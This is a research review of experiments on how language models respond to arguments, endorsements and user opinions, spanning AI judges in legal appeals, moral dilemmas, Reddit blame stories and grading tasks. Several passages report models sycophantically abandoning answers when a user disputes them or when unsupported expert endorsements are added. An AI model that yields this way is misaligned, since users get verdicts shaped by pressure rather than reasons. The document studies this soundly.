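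Chance alone also produces a positive score, since the formula ignores which advocate won more often. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would score about √(2/π) × 0.5/√100 ≈ 0.04. All 20 judges scored higher, with population scores from 0.08 to 0.20. These scores mean that, across all pairs, the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of trials, depending on the judge. (Suttle and Lillis put the upper figure at 71%, but their highest published score is 0.2008.) In each judge's most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials. At the upper end, swapping the advocates would change a party's chance of winning by about 81 percentage points on the same facts and law.

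### What a low score means

A judge may favour neither advocate because it has formed its own view of the case, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help to distinguish these explanations. In the first, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In the second, which used a single advocate, a judge first decided the case from the facts alone and then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite outcome, either in a new conversation or as a user's reply to its first answer.

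| Judge | Population score, two advocates | Ruling changed when order reversed | Changed after one argument, new conversation | Changed after one argument, own answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
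| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.13 | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% | 59% |

(The population scores come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the arguments from the real case. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the later tests.)

GPT-5 nano had the lowest two-advocate score, but when the order was reversed, it changed its ruling more often than it would have by choosing at random. It was also among the easiest models to sway with a single argument. Its low score therefore probably reflects an inability to choose between competing arguments. Gemini and GPT-5.1 were hard to sway in every test, which suggests that they already favored particular outcomes in the cases.

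Three of the 20 judges significantly favoured the party presented first, and five significantly favoured the party presented second. Some rulings would have changed even if the order of the parties had not been reversed. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two of its runs should differ in at most about 6% of cases, compared with 18% after the reversal. But reading arguments might itself make a judge less consistent, so repeating each prompt in its original order would have been a better control.

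The contrast between one advocate and two matters for the moral experiments because nearly all of them present only one side. A model that agrees with whatever it reads will shift after any one-sided argument, good or bad. When two advocates contradict each other, the model can't simply agree with what it reads, and it can favour one argument consistently only by responding to some difference between them. That difference could be more polished prose rather than better reasoning.

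All four Claude judges changed their rulings more often when their first answer was visible, by 31 to 59 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy towards a user who disputes the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma, which switched less often when its earlier choice was visible, although in that experiment the disagreement came from another model. The single-advocate trials can't show how much the reasons contributed, because they used only GPT-5.1's arguments and lacked a no-argument control.

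On factual questions, researchers can also check whether adding an opposing debater makes verdicts more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a single adviser with two debaters on claims about Covid and climate change. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B judged more accurately when a single adviser argued for the correct answer and much less accurately when it argued for the wrong one. Two debaters improved accuracy less than a single correct adviser did, but with less risk of reducing it.

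### Better points or better prose

GPT-5.1 could have won so often because it found better legal points, or because it presented the same points more persuasively. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates only the facts and the legal question for half of the arguments, and added a summary of the arguments from the real case for the other half. They assumed that appellate lawyers had already found most of the best points. If GPT-4o lost because it missed those points, the summary should have helped it win more often.

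The gap between advocates hardly narrowed. The average population score across the 20 judges fell from 0.137 to 0.131. According to the published scores, 13 judges became less persuadable, six became more so and one stayed the same, although Suttle and Lillis count 14 decreases. None of the changes was statistically significant. Presentation may therefore explain much of GPT-5.1's advantage. But even with the same summary as another advocate, GPT-5.1 might choose more relevant points or apply them more carefully to the facts, and both are differences of substance.

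In a more direct test, an advocate argued against itself, with the summary given to only one side. The table shows how often the side with the summary won. For comparison, the last column shows how often the stronger advocate won in each judge's most unequal pair of advocates when neither had a summary.

| Judge | GPT-4o against itself | GPT-5.1 against itself | Most unequal pair of advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
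| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 68% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% | 72% |

The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups. If the match-ups were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 0.0039, but the four judges heard the same advocates on the same 15 cases, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had missed more of the good points. With all four judges combined, the effect was significant only for GPT-4o.

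This is reasonable evidence that legal content has some influence, but a summary written in legal language could also make an argument sound more specific and authoritative. No trial kept the legal points fixed and changed only their wording, so, as Suttle and Lillis acknowledge, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from content and how much from wording.

Their comparison between countries provides weaker evidence. They assumed that models have learned more American law than English or Irish law, so advocates can find better legal points in American cases. If substance persuades, a stronger advocate should have a larger advantage there. Persuadability was lower on the Irish cases than on the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but it varied significantly between the three jurisdictions in only 13. The opposite prediction is also plausible, since a judge that has learned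 little Irish law can get more information from its advocates. With five cases from each country, the difference could also be due to the particular cases.

As advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 seem to have differed in the points they chose as well as in their wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the main argument in every submission as an appeal to the text of the law, its purpose, its fit with the wider legal system, or precedent. GPT-4o relied mainly on purpose in 66% of its submissions and on text in 14%, whereas GPT-5.1 relied mainly on each in about 35%. Submissions that relied mainly on text won more often. Both models argued both sides of the same 15 cases, so their choices can't have differed because one had weaker cases and appealed to purpose for lack of a better argument. However, Claude's labels for the main argument matched the researchers' reference labels only half the time.

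Four Qwen judges and one version of GPT-5 nano significantly favoured whichever advocate made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro and one version of GPT-5.1 favoured the one who made fewer. The judges that favoured more arguments may have treated the number as a peripheral cue, or the extra arguments may have been good ones.

To separate substance from wording, an experimenter could write up the same legal points in plain and in polished prose, then have lawyers check that both versions make the same points. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) takes a similar approach to research writing, generating texts in different styles from the same substance. It defines a stronger style as one that broadens a work's implications, and a weaker style as one that stresses limits and prerequisites. In a legal or moral argument, that difference would also affect quality,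 so the polished version would have to claim exactly as much as the plain one.

Emotional appeals are just as hard to isolate. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of decisions stayed the same, and 15 of the models became slightly harsher on average. But the statements also contained factual claims, such as that the victim had attacked the defendant with a bottle. A juror could respond to such a claim, or doubt it, without being affected by the emotion.

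### Human ratings of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party in the same case but came from different advocates. The graduates chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge, so their choices reflect persuasiveness more than quality. The table shows how often they chose each advocate's argument.

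| Advocate | Graduate A | Graduate B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates agreed with the judge models that GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. Suttle and Lillis infer that the models respond to some features that the graduates did not consider important.

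The inference is plausible, but the ratings are a weak test of it. The graduates chose the same argument in only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance (kappa = 0.116). Each advocate appeared in 90 pairs, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. None of the four win rates based on Graduate B's choices differs significantly from 50%. The comparison also uses each advocate's overall record rather than individual arguments. It would be more informative to take the 100 pairs on which the graduates agreed, show judge models each argument against the same opposing one, and see whether the preferred argument wins more often.

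Even reliable ratings might not predict which arguments persuade. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. But when a judge model compared the arguments directly, it tended to rate the ones that went against the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

### From legal to moral arguments

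Experimenters could use the same random assignment for moral questions. Two advocates could argue about whether parents may post photos of their children and then switch sides, which would largely remove the effect of the judge's own leaning. The experimenters should also reverse the order of the arguments, because that alone often changed the legal rulings.

Statutes and precedents make the legal results harder to apply to moral questions. The judge models had to say how a court should decide, and someone can think the law favours one party but believe that outcome is morally wrong. An advocate can also cite a precedent the judge doesn't know, which justifies changing the ruling just as a new fact would, whereas many moral arguments supply no new information. Legal citations can also mislead. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that models were too trusting of false information that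 looked authoritative, and that superficial formatting affected their legal answers.

The 24,000 trials also reuse the same 15 cases, so they are much better evidence of how the judges handle these disputes than of how legal argument works in general. Suttle (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Dread?* that other cases, areas of law or prompts might give different results. He also points out that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than the models, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges.

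## What moves moral verdicts when the argument is no better

Reversing the order of two legal arguments changed many rulings, although the arguments themselves were no better or worse. Moral verdicts also shift for reasons unrelated to argument quality, and any apparent effect of quality should be compared with the size of those shifts. Suppose a strong argument moves a model's verdicts 10 points further than a weak one. If merely telling the model that experts agree would move its verdicts 30 points, the strong argument could owe its whole advantage to sounding slightly more expert. If telling it so would move them only 1 point, better reasoning is a much more likely cause.

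### Endorsement without reasons

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer, without giving a reason. The claims ranged from several credible reviewers suggesting an answer to leading experts definitively stating that it was the only correct one. The models, all fairly old by now, ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. They answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels the right answer to each question. The study combined two kinds of endorser, three strengths of endorsement, two directions and three sets of instructions, which produced 972,000 responses.

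The *harmful compliance rate* is how often a model abandoned an answer that matched the label when the endorsement favoured the other option. The *beneficial compliance rate* is how often it corrected an answer that contradicted the label when the endorsement favoured the labelled option. Kim and Flanigan divide one by the other:

A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

If A is above 1, the model yields to an endorsement more often when doing so improves its answer than when it makes the answer worse. If A is 1, it yields equally often in both cases. The table shows results for the strongest endorsements under ordinary instructions, with accuracy measured before any endorsement.

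| Model | Factual accuracy | Factual A | Moral accuracy | Moral harmful rate | Moral beneficial rate | Moral A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
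| Average of all nine | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can filter social pressure by its direction on factual questions but not on moral ones. But three of the nine models had a factual A below 1, and GPT-4o's 3.26 raises the average. Dividing the average beneficial rate by the average harmful rate gives only 1.26. The difference between factual and moral A was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

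### What a ratio of 1 can show

A more serious problem with the moral result is that the models' answers matched the labels only about half the time (47.9% to 53.4%, depending on the model). The standard error for 2,000 questions is 1.1 points, so only Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored more than two standard errors above chance.

Both kinds of endorsement support the option the model rejected. The harmful rate covers cases where the model's original answer matches the label, and the beneficial rate covers cases where it doesn't. If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers and to how easily it changes them, they split those answers into two random halves. The model should then change its answer about equally often in each half, so A should be close to 1 however well or badly the model judges endorsements.

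An invented model shows how much A depends on accuracy. It is sure of its answer to 60 questions in every 100 and guesses at the other 40. An endorsement of the opposite option overturns 10% of its sure answers and 60% of its guesses, and it never considers whether the endorsement is likely to be true. On factual questions, all 60 sure answers and half of the guesses are right. The two rates are

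harmful: (60 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.60) / 80 = 22.5%

beneficial: (20 × 0.60) / 20 = 60%

and A is about 2.7. Now suppose that someone labelled 100 moral questions by tossing a coin. Half of the sure answers and half of the guesses match the labels, so both rates are

(30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.60) / 50 = 30%

and A is 1. The model responded to endorsements in exactly the same way on both sets of questions. It appears selective on the factual set only because it is more often right when it is sure.

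Chance accuracy doesn't guarantee an A of 1. A model could know something about the right answers that its first responses didn't show, and so give way to pressure more readily when it was wrong. There is no sign of this in the moral results. But failing to find such hidden knowledge is a much weaker result than finding that a model cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

It is unclear why accuracy was so low. The appendix describes the items only as binary verification tasks with options A and B, and includes no complete moral question. The models' moral judgments may differ from the ETHICS labels on half of the cases, or the conversion to two options may have attached some labels to the wrong option. The models could also have favoured one letter when a question was confusing. Since the labelled answer was A for half of the questions, a model that always chose A would score 50%.

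Kim and Flanigan ran two checks that might seem to answer the objection. One removed the questions that divided the models but did not remove the mismatch between their answers and the labels. It kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models had given the same answer, and moral A was still 0.94. Their published counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions passed this test. Only about 18% would have passed if the models had answered independently at random, so their answers had something in common. Yet the answers to the moral questions that passed matched the labels only 51.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the factual questions that passed.

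The other check used only answers that a model had given a probability above 0.9. Endorsements overturned 41.2% of these answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. This is some evidence that confident moral answers are easier to overturn, although the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the models (p = 0.078). The result has no bearing on A, because the researchers published only the harmful rate for these answers. A model can also be very confident in an answer that is unrelated to the label.

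A better test would use moral questions on which the models' first answers match the labels much more often than chance. It would compare right and wrong answers that a model had given with equal confidence. If endorsements of the right answer were still more persuasive, confidence alone could not explain the difference.

The size of the compliance rates does not depend on the labels and is the more useful result for anyone measuring a quality effect. A strong endorsement without reasons overturned about 37% of moral answers on average, ranging from about one in ten for Llama 3.1 70B to about two in three for GPT-4o mini. Experts had slightly more influence than majorities, with harmful rates of 40.2% and 34.3%. Asking for brief reasoning or for independent judgment changed how often the models complied but did not significantly change moral A.

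These figures probably overstate the effect of endorsement. They include answers that would have changed on a second run without it. Huang and Zhang subtracted such changes in their experiment. The ordinary instructions also told the models to analyse the "given context" before choosing, and the endorsement was part of that context, so some models may have treated it as information to use.

### The distance between two views

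An argument's influence can also depend on the model's initial position. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and asked for a preference from 1 to 7. One dilemma was whether the last hospital bed should go to a single young adult or to a middle-aged parent of three. The researchers then reminded the model of its answer and added a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. A model that had answered 5, leaning towards the parent, might be given the argument for 1 that the young adult probably had more years to live.

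Wang and Koch calculated the average rating from token probabilities for seven of the models and sampled 20 answers for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's position and the advocated one disappeared after the argument.

| Model | Advocated view 1–2 steps away | Advocated view 4–6 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |
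| GPT-5.4 mini | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 28% |

Most models moved a smaller share of the way toward the advocated view when it was far from their own. Wang and Koch compare this to a finding in social psychology that people accommodate views within a certain range of their own and reject views outside it. Arguments for distant views often made a model's original answer less likely without leading it to choose the advocated one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose a position four or more steps away, but arguments for positions exactly four steps away reduced the probability of its original answer by about 35 percentage points on average.

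A model can close a smaller share of a larger gap and still shift further. GPT-5.4 mini's rating moves by about 0.9 of a step if it closes 43% of a two-step gap, and by 1.2 steps if it closes 24% of a five-step gap. By the same calculation, GPT-4o moves less toward a view five steps away (about 0.35 of a step) than toward one two steps away (0.6). Experimenters who measure the total shift, rather than the share of the gap closed, may find that distance increases it, reduces it or makes little difference, depending on the model.

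Wang and Koch found that in seven of eight models, each extra step between the advocated position and the model's own view reduced the rise in the advocated position's probability by 3 to 9 percentage points. To test whether this was only because good arguments for extreme positions are harder to write, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position advocated, without telling it how far each argument was from a model's own view. Controlling for these ratings, length and emotional tone changed the distance coefficient by only 3% to 19%, and made it larger in six of the eight models.

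This is good evidence that weaker arguments do not fully explain the effect of distance, but the quality of the arguments could also matter. The paper does not report how strongly the ratings alone predicted a model's movement. Together with length and tone, the ratings explained an additional 2 to 6 percentage points of the variation, so quality may have had a modest effect.

The range of quality was probably narrow too, since GPT-4o wrote every argument under instructions to be persuasive. Including some deliberately bad arguments would have made any effect of quality easier to detect. The ratings also measured persuasiveness rather than cogency. Controlling for an imprecise rating can't fully remove the influence of actual quality, so some of the distance effect may still be due to weak arguments for extreme positions.

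Another reason to compare arguments for exactly the same conclusion is that a model might move a smaller fraction of the way toward a conclusion that is further from its initial view. If the strong argument's conclusion is further away than the weak one's, this could make it look as though argument quality had no effect.

Wang and Koch suggest that the distance effect is specific to moral judgment, because three of the four models they tested on 17 factual questions showed no clear effect. But those models hardly moved towards the false answers at any distance, so there was little movement for distance to reduce. There might also be no distance effect on moral questions where a model moves as little.

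### Whose view it is and how many share it

In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave the model no argument. They added only a line stating that the model itself, the user or another AI assistant had previously answered with a particular number, which was always one the model had not preferred. They counted the model as adopting the planted number if it then gave that number a higher probability than its original answer.

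| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The same number could influence GPT-4o five times as much when it appeared to be the model's own earlier choice. In a smaller test with four models, most of this effect depended on the word "your" in "your previous answer". The newer models were much less susceptible, but none of the eight models adopted a number more often when it came from the user than when it seemed to be their own. Experimenters therefore have to control for whether an answer appears to be the model's own, as well as for deference to the user.

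Different wording could still easily change the newer models' verdicts. GPT-5.4 adopted a position in 85% of cases when an added line told it to consider that position carefully, without endorsing it, but in 7% when the line said that some people thought the position reasonable. GPT-5.4 may have read the first line as an instruction to choose that position. An experimenter who introduces a strong argument with "consider this carefully" and a weak one with "some people say" could therefore create a large difference in verdicts that is unrelated to the arguments.

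Wang and Koch also had models discuss the dilemmas in groups of four. One model answered, three copies of it argued for assigned positions, and the first model answered again. The researchers counted the first model as yielding if the probability of its initial answer fell below 0.5.

| Model | All three disagree | One agrees, two disagree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 3% | 19% |
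| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 52% | 9% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 90% | 56% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 85% | 35% |

A single ally made a large difference to GPT-4o, as it did to people in the classic conformity experiments that inspired the design. Wang and Koch interpret the results as resistance to social pressure in the more capable models. But the other participants gave reasons, so replacing an opponent with an ally also removed an opposing argument and added a supporting one. The model may have been responding to the arguments, to how many participants took each side, or to both. If each participant had stated only a number, the model could not have been responding to their arguments.

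Surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that GPT-4o yielded more often when everyone agreed with it than when two out of three opposed it. This may be because some of its supporters argued for a more extreme number on the same side. If GPT-4o moved from 5 to 7 in response, the measure would count that as abandoning its answer, even though it had become more convinced of the same view.

Argument quality also varied within the groups. In a sample of 175 messages, average persuasiveness on a 7-point scale fell from 3.96 when the assigned position matched the first model's own answer to 2.64 when it was six steps away. This makes the effect of distance harder to separate from the effect of quality in these discussions than with the one- or two-sentence arguments.

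### How people describe their own conduct

Users who ask for moral advice often include their own opinion of what they did. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much this affects models' verdicts, using 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited each story in six ways intended to shift the blame without changing the main events.

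| Edit | Intended effect | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator admits having acted this way before | Blame the narrator | 12.1% |
| Narrator's acquaintances disapprove | Blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | Blame the narrator | 10.5% |
| Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | Clear the narrator | 11.0% |
| Other party has acted this way before | Clear the narrator | 10.6% |
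| Narrator's acquaintances approve | Clear the narrator | 9.1% |

Overall, these edits changed 10.8% of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as mentioning the weather or removing a background detail, changed 7.5%, so most of the changes would probably have happened without any attempt at persuasion. The difference between the two rates was 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 3.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.4 for each of the other two models.

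Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare the edits with a higher noise level of 8.3%, the proportion of unedited stories on which three runs of a model did not all give the same verdict. This comparison is too strict. They ran each edited story only once and checked the result against the most common verdict of the three, and three runs have more chances to disagree than one. The trivial edits are a better control because they went through the same procedure as the persuasive ones.

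The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Adding that acquaintances disapproved raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Blame also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong. If the models simply agreed with their users, it should have fallen. In one story, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. He originally asked whether he was wrong to question her decision. When an edit replaced that question with a claim of innocence, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

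The three edits meant to clear the narrator turned 1,404 verdicts against the narrator and 938 in the narrator's favour. This imbalance isn't fully explained by most stories having started with a verdict in the narrator's favour, which left more verdicts that could turn against the narrator. Trivial edits turned 239 verdicts against the narrator and 490 in the narrator's favour, according to counts obtained by subtracting the published figures for the other kinds of edit from the total.

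Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-justification as suspicious. The edits may instead have changed the moral facts. The researchers told Gemini to remove any statement that contradicted the new claim of innocence, and in one case it deleted the narrator's remark about feeling bad for blowing up at someone. Someone who regrets losing their temper has arguably behaved better than someone who thinks it was justified. A history of similar behaviour is also relevant to blame, so a model that changes its verdict after learning of one may be responding sensibly. The result for self-justification would be clearer if the researchers had used only stories from which Gemini deleted nothing.

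Even with these complications, the backfire shows that a verdict does not always move towards the user's opinion. Huang and Zhang found large shifts towards users who disagreed with a verdict the model had just given. When the opinion backfired, it was part of a story the model was judging for the first time, and the person expressing it had an obvious interest in being cleared. A model might reasonably give that person's opinion less weight.

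Changes in presentation had larger effects than any of the persuasive edits. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. The retellings also used verdict labels reworded to fit the third person, which could explain part of the effect. In a separate test with 100 unedited stories, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. That sample had equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so it included many of the shared-blame and no-blame cases that flip most easily, which may have raised the rate. Even so, experimenters should keep the instructions in the same place when comparing strong and weak arguments.

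### Comparing these shifts with the effect of arguments

Wang and Koch tested short arguments and positions without arguments on the same dilemmas, so we can roughly compare their effects for two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. Because these models put nearly all their probability on a single answer, an average rise of 0.09 in the probability of an advocated position means that the model switched to it in about 9% of cases.

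| What the model read | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|
| A short argument for the position | 9% | 18% |
| That some people think it reasonable | 6% | 28% |
| That it was another AI's previous answer | 7% | 14% |
| That it was the user's previous answer | 12% | 13% |
| That it was the model's own previous answer | 19% | 41% |

By this measure, reasons did not clearly work better than attribution alone. But the arguments were at a disadvantage. They always supported a position on the opposite side of the scale, whereas many of the planted numbers were on the model's own side and so tended to be closer. For arguments only two steps away, the figures were 39% and 47%. The model also saw its real previous answer next to the argument, which may have encouraged it to stay consistent. Wang and Koch would have needed to plant the same numbers with and without an argument to find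 out what the reasons added.

Comparisons between experiments are even less exact, because the experiments used different questions and models. For the first two rows below, Nogueira and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared better and worse arguments, using imperfect proxies for quality. The other rows come from changes that did not improve the arguments.

| Comparison | Difference in how often the verdict or response changed |
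|---|---|
| Strongest and weakest persuader, committed targets (Nogueira and colleagues) | 12 points |
| Replies that did and did not persuade a Reddit poster (Chen and colleagues) | 8 to 18 points |
| Strong endorsement without reasons (Kim and Flanigan) | 10 to 68 points, including random changes |
| A user's fairly confident opinion (Huang and Zhang) | 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 38 for GPT-5 mini |
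| Persuasive and trivial edits to a story (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | 2 to 5 points |

For many models, an endorsement or an opinion without reasons had a larger effect than the difference between better and worse arguments. If only the strong argument mentioned that most ethicists agreed, that phrase alone could easily produce a 12-point gap, though a narrator's brief self-defence in a long story probably could not. The effect of endorsements also varies between models. They overturned about 13% of GPT-4o's moral answers and 68% of GPT-4o mini's, so a 12-point effect of argument quality would be more impressive in GPT-4o. The no-argument control therefore has to use the same model and dilemmas as the arguments.

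## Grading arguments and yielding to them

A model that changes its verdict as much for a bad argument as for a good one may be unable to tell them apart, or it may recognise the better argument but yield to the user either way. Verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a quality effect near zero.

An experimenter can separate grading from yielding by testing the same model on the same arguments in two ways. In one conversation, she asks it which of the two arguments about children's photographs is better, without giving her own opinion. This task is *grading*. In other conversations, a user presents each argument as their own, and she measures how far the model's verdict moves towards the user's conclusion. This movement is *yielding*. A model can yield without assessing anything, as *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026)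 points out about legal rulings.

| Grades | Shifts in verdict | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument graded higher | Larger after the strong argument | The model responds to a difference it can recognise |
| Strong argument graded higher | Equal | The model can recognise the difference but yields anyway |
| Equal | Equal | The model can't tell the arguments apart |
| Equal | Larger after the strong argument | The verdict responds to something the grades miss |

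The second row covers two kinds of failure. A model might knowingly accept a bad argument, or it might accept one without assessing it. The second kind can happen because a grading prompt asks the model to look for flaws and a user's message usually doesn't, so the model might miss a flaw in conversation that it would find if asked. Similarly, students with nothing at stake in the examination policy were able to assess the arguments but had little reason to.

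### How well models grade

Early chat models differed greatly in how well they graded arguments. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, gave four of them 833 political debates from a defunct website and asked which side had argued more convincingly, or whether it was a tie. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of the site's voters. GPT-4 was correct in 60.5% of debates, GPT-3.5 in 42.7%, Mistral 7B in 37.7% and Llama 2 70B in 24.9%. Random guessing would be correct in 33.3%.

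Individual voters agreed with the majority 60.7% of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as a person. The voters' figure may be inflated, because in one of the paper's two descriptions of it, each voter's own vote helped decide the majority. The comparison also tests persuasiveness more than cogency, since the two sides of a debate defend opposite conclusions, and both the voters and GPT-4 may have favoured the side they already agreed with.

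More recently, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a small model, Gemma 4 4B, compare 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders, and they gave the same pairs to the larger Gemma 4 31B. The arguments in each pair shared a topic but not necessarily a conclusion, and crowd workers had already rated their quality.

| | Gemma 4 4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a consistent winner | 66.5% | 89.3% |
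| Agreement with the crowd on those pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Agreement where the crowd barely preferred either | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement where the crowd's preference was strongest | 93.3% | 95.0% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that their judge rates argument quality the way human annotators do. The smaller model's 78.5% excludes the third of pairs on which it picked no consistent winner. If such pairs count as half right, the smaller model's agreement falls to about 69% and the larger model's to 77%. On a set of debate posts that three experts had rated using the fifteen-dimension taxonomy, the larger model's rank correlation with each expert was between 0.45 and 0.47, within the range of the experts' correlations with one another (0.43 to 0.55).

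These models can therefore usually distinguish between arguments that people find clearly unequal. If a model like the larger Gemma yielded equally to a cogent argument and an obviously circular one, it would probably not be because it couldn't grade them. With two fairly good arguments, such as those of two capable persuaders, an inability to grade them might be the whole explanation, since both models were close to chance when the crowd had little preference.

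A model's grades can agree with people's ratings and still depend on style. The researchers also asked the models to judge logic and rhetoric separately. When the smaller model picked an overall winner, its choice matched its pick on rhetoric in 94% of pairs and its pick on logic in 82%. For the larger model, the figures were 89% for rhetoric and 99% for logic.

A model's grades also don't necessarily predict which arguments change its answers. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes an experiment in which models answered contested questions after reading two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". The researchers measured how often a model's answer agreed with each paragraph when it was paired with those on the other side. These rates had little correlation with the models' answers when asked directly whether they found a paragraph convincing. There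 was no user to please, so sycophancy can't easily explain the mismatch. Judging a paragraph alone may be harder than comparing two, which could explain it, but the result is still a reason to measure grades and verdicts separately.

### The same challenge side by side and in conversation

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, come closest to running both tasks on the same material. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Most of the questions were not moral, and each had an agreed answer. The researchers selected questions on which another model had given a different answer, then used that model's written reasoning to challenge the tested model. The tested model's first answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

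In the conversational version, the challenge came in the user's next message. In the grading version, the model saw its original answer and the challenge together and had to choose the more accurate of the two. The table shows how often each model chose the challenge.

| Model | Wrong challenge, grading | Wrong challenge, conversation | Right challenge, grading | Right challenge, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
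| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 23.5% | 39.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3% | 20.8% | 39.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1% | 66.5% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.3% | 27.5% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 80.3% | 69.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7% | 49.6% | 55.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 89.1% |
| Average | 31.1% | 45.2% | 55.7% | 66.4% |

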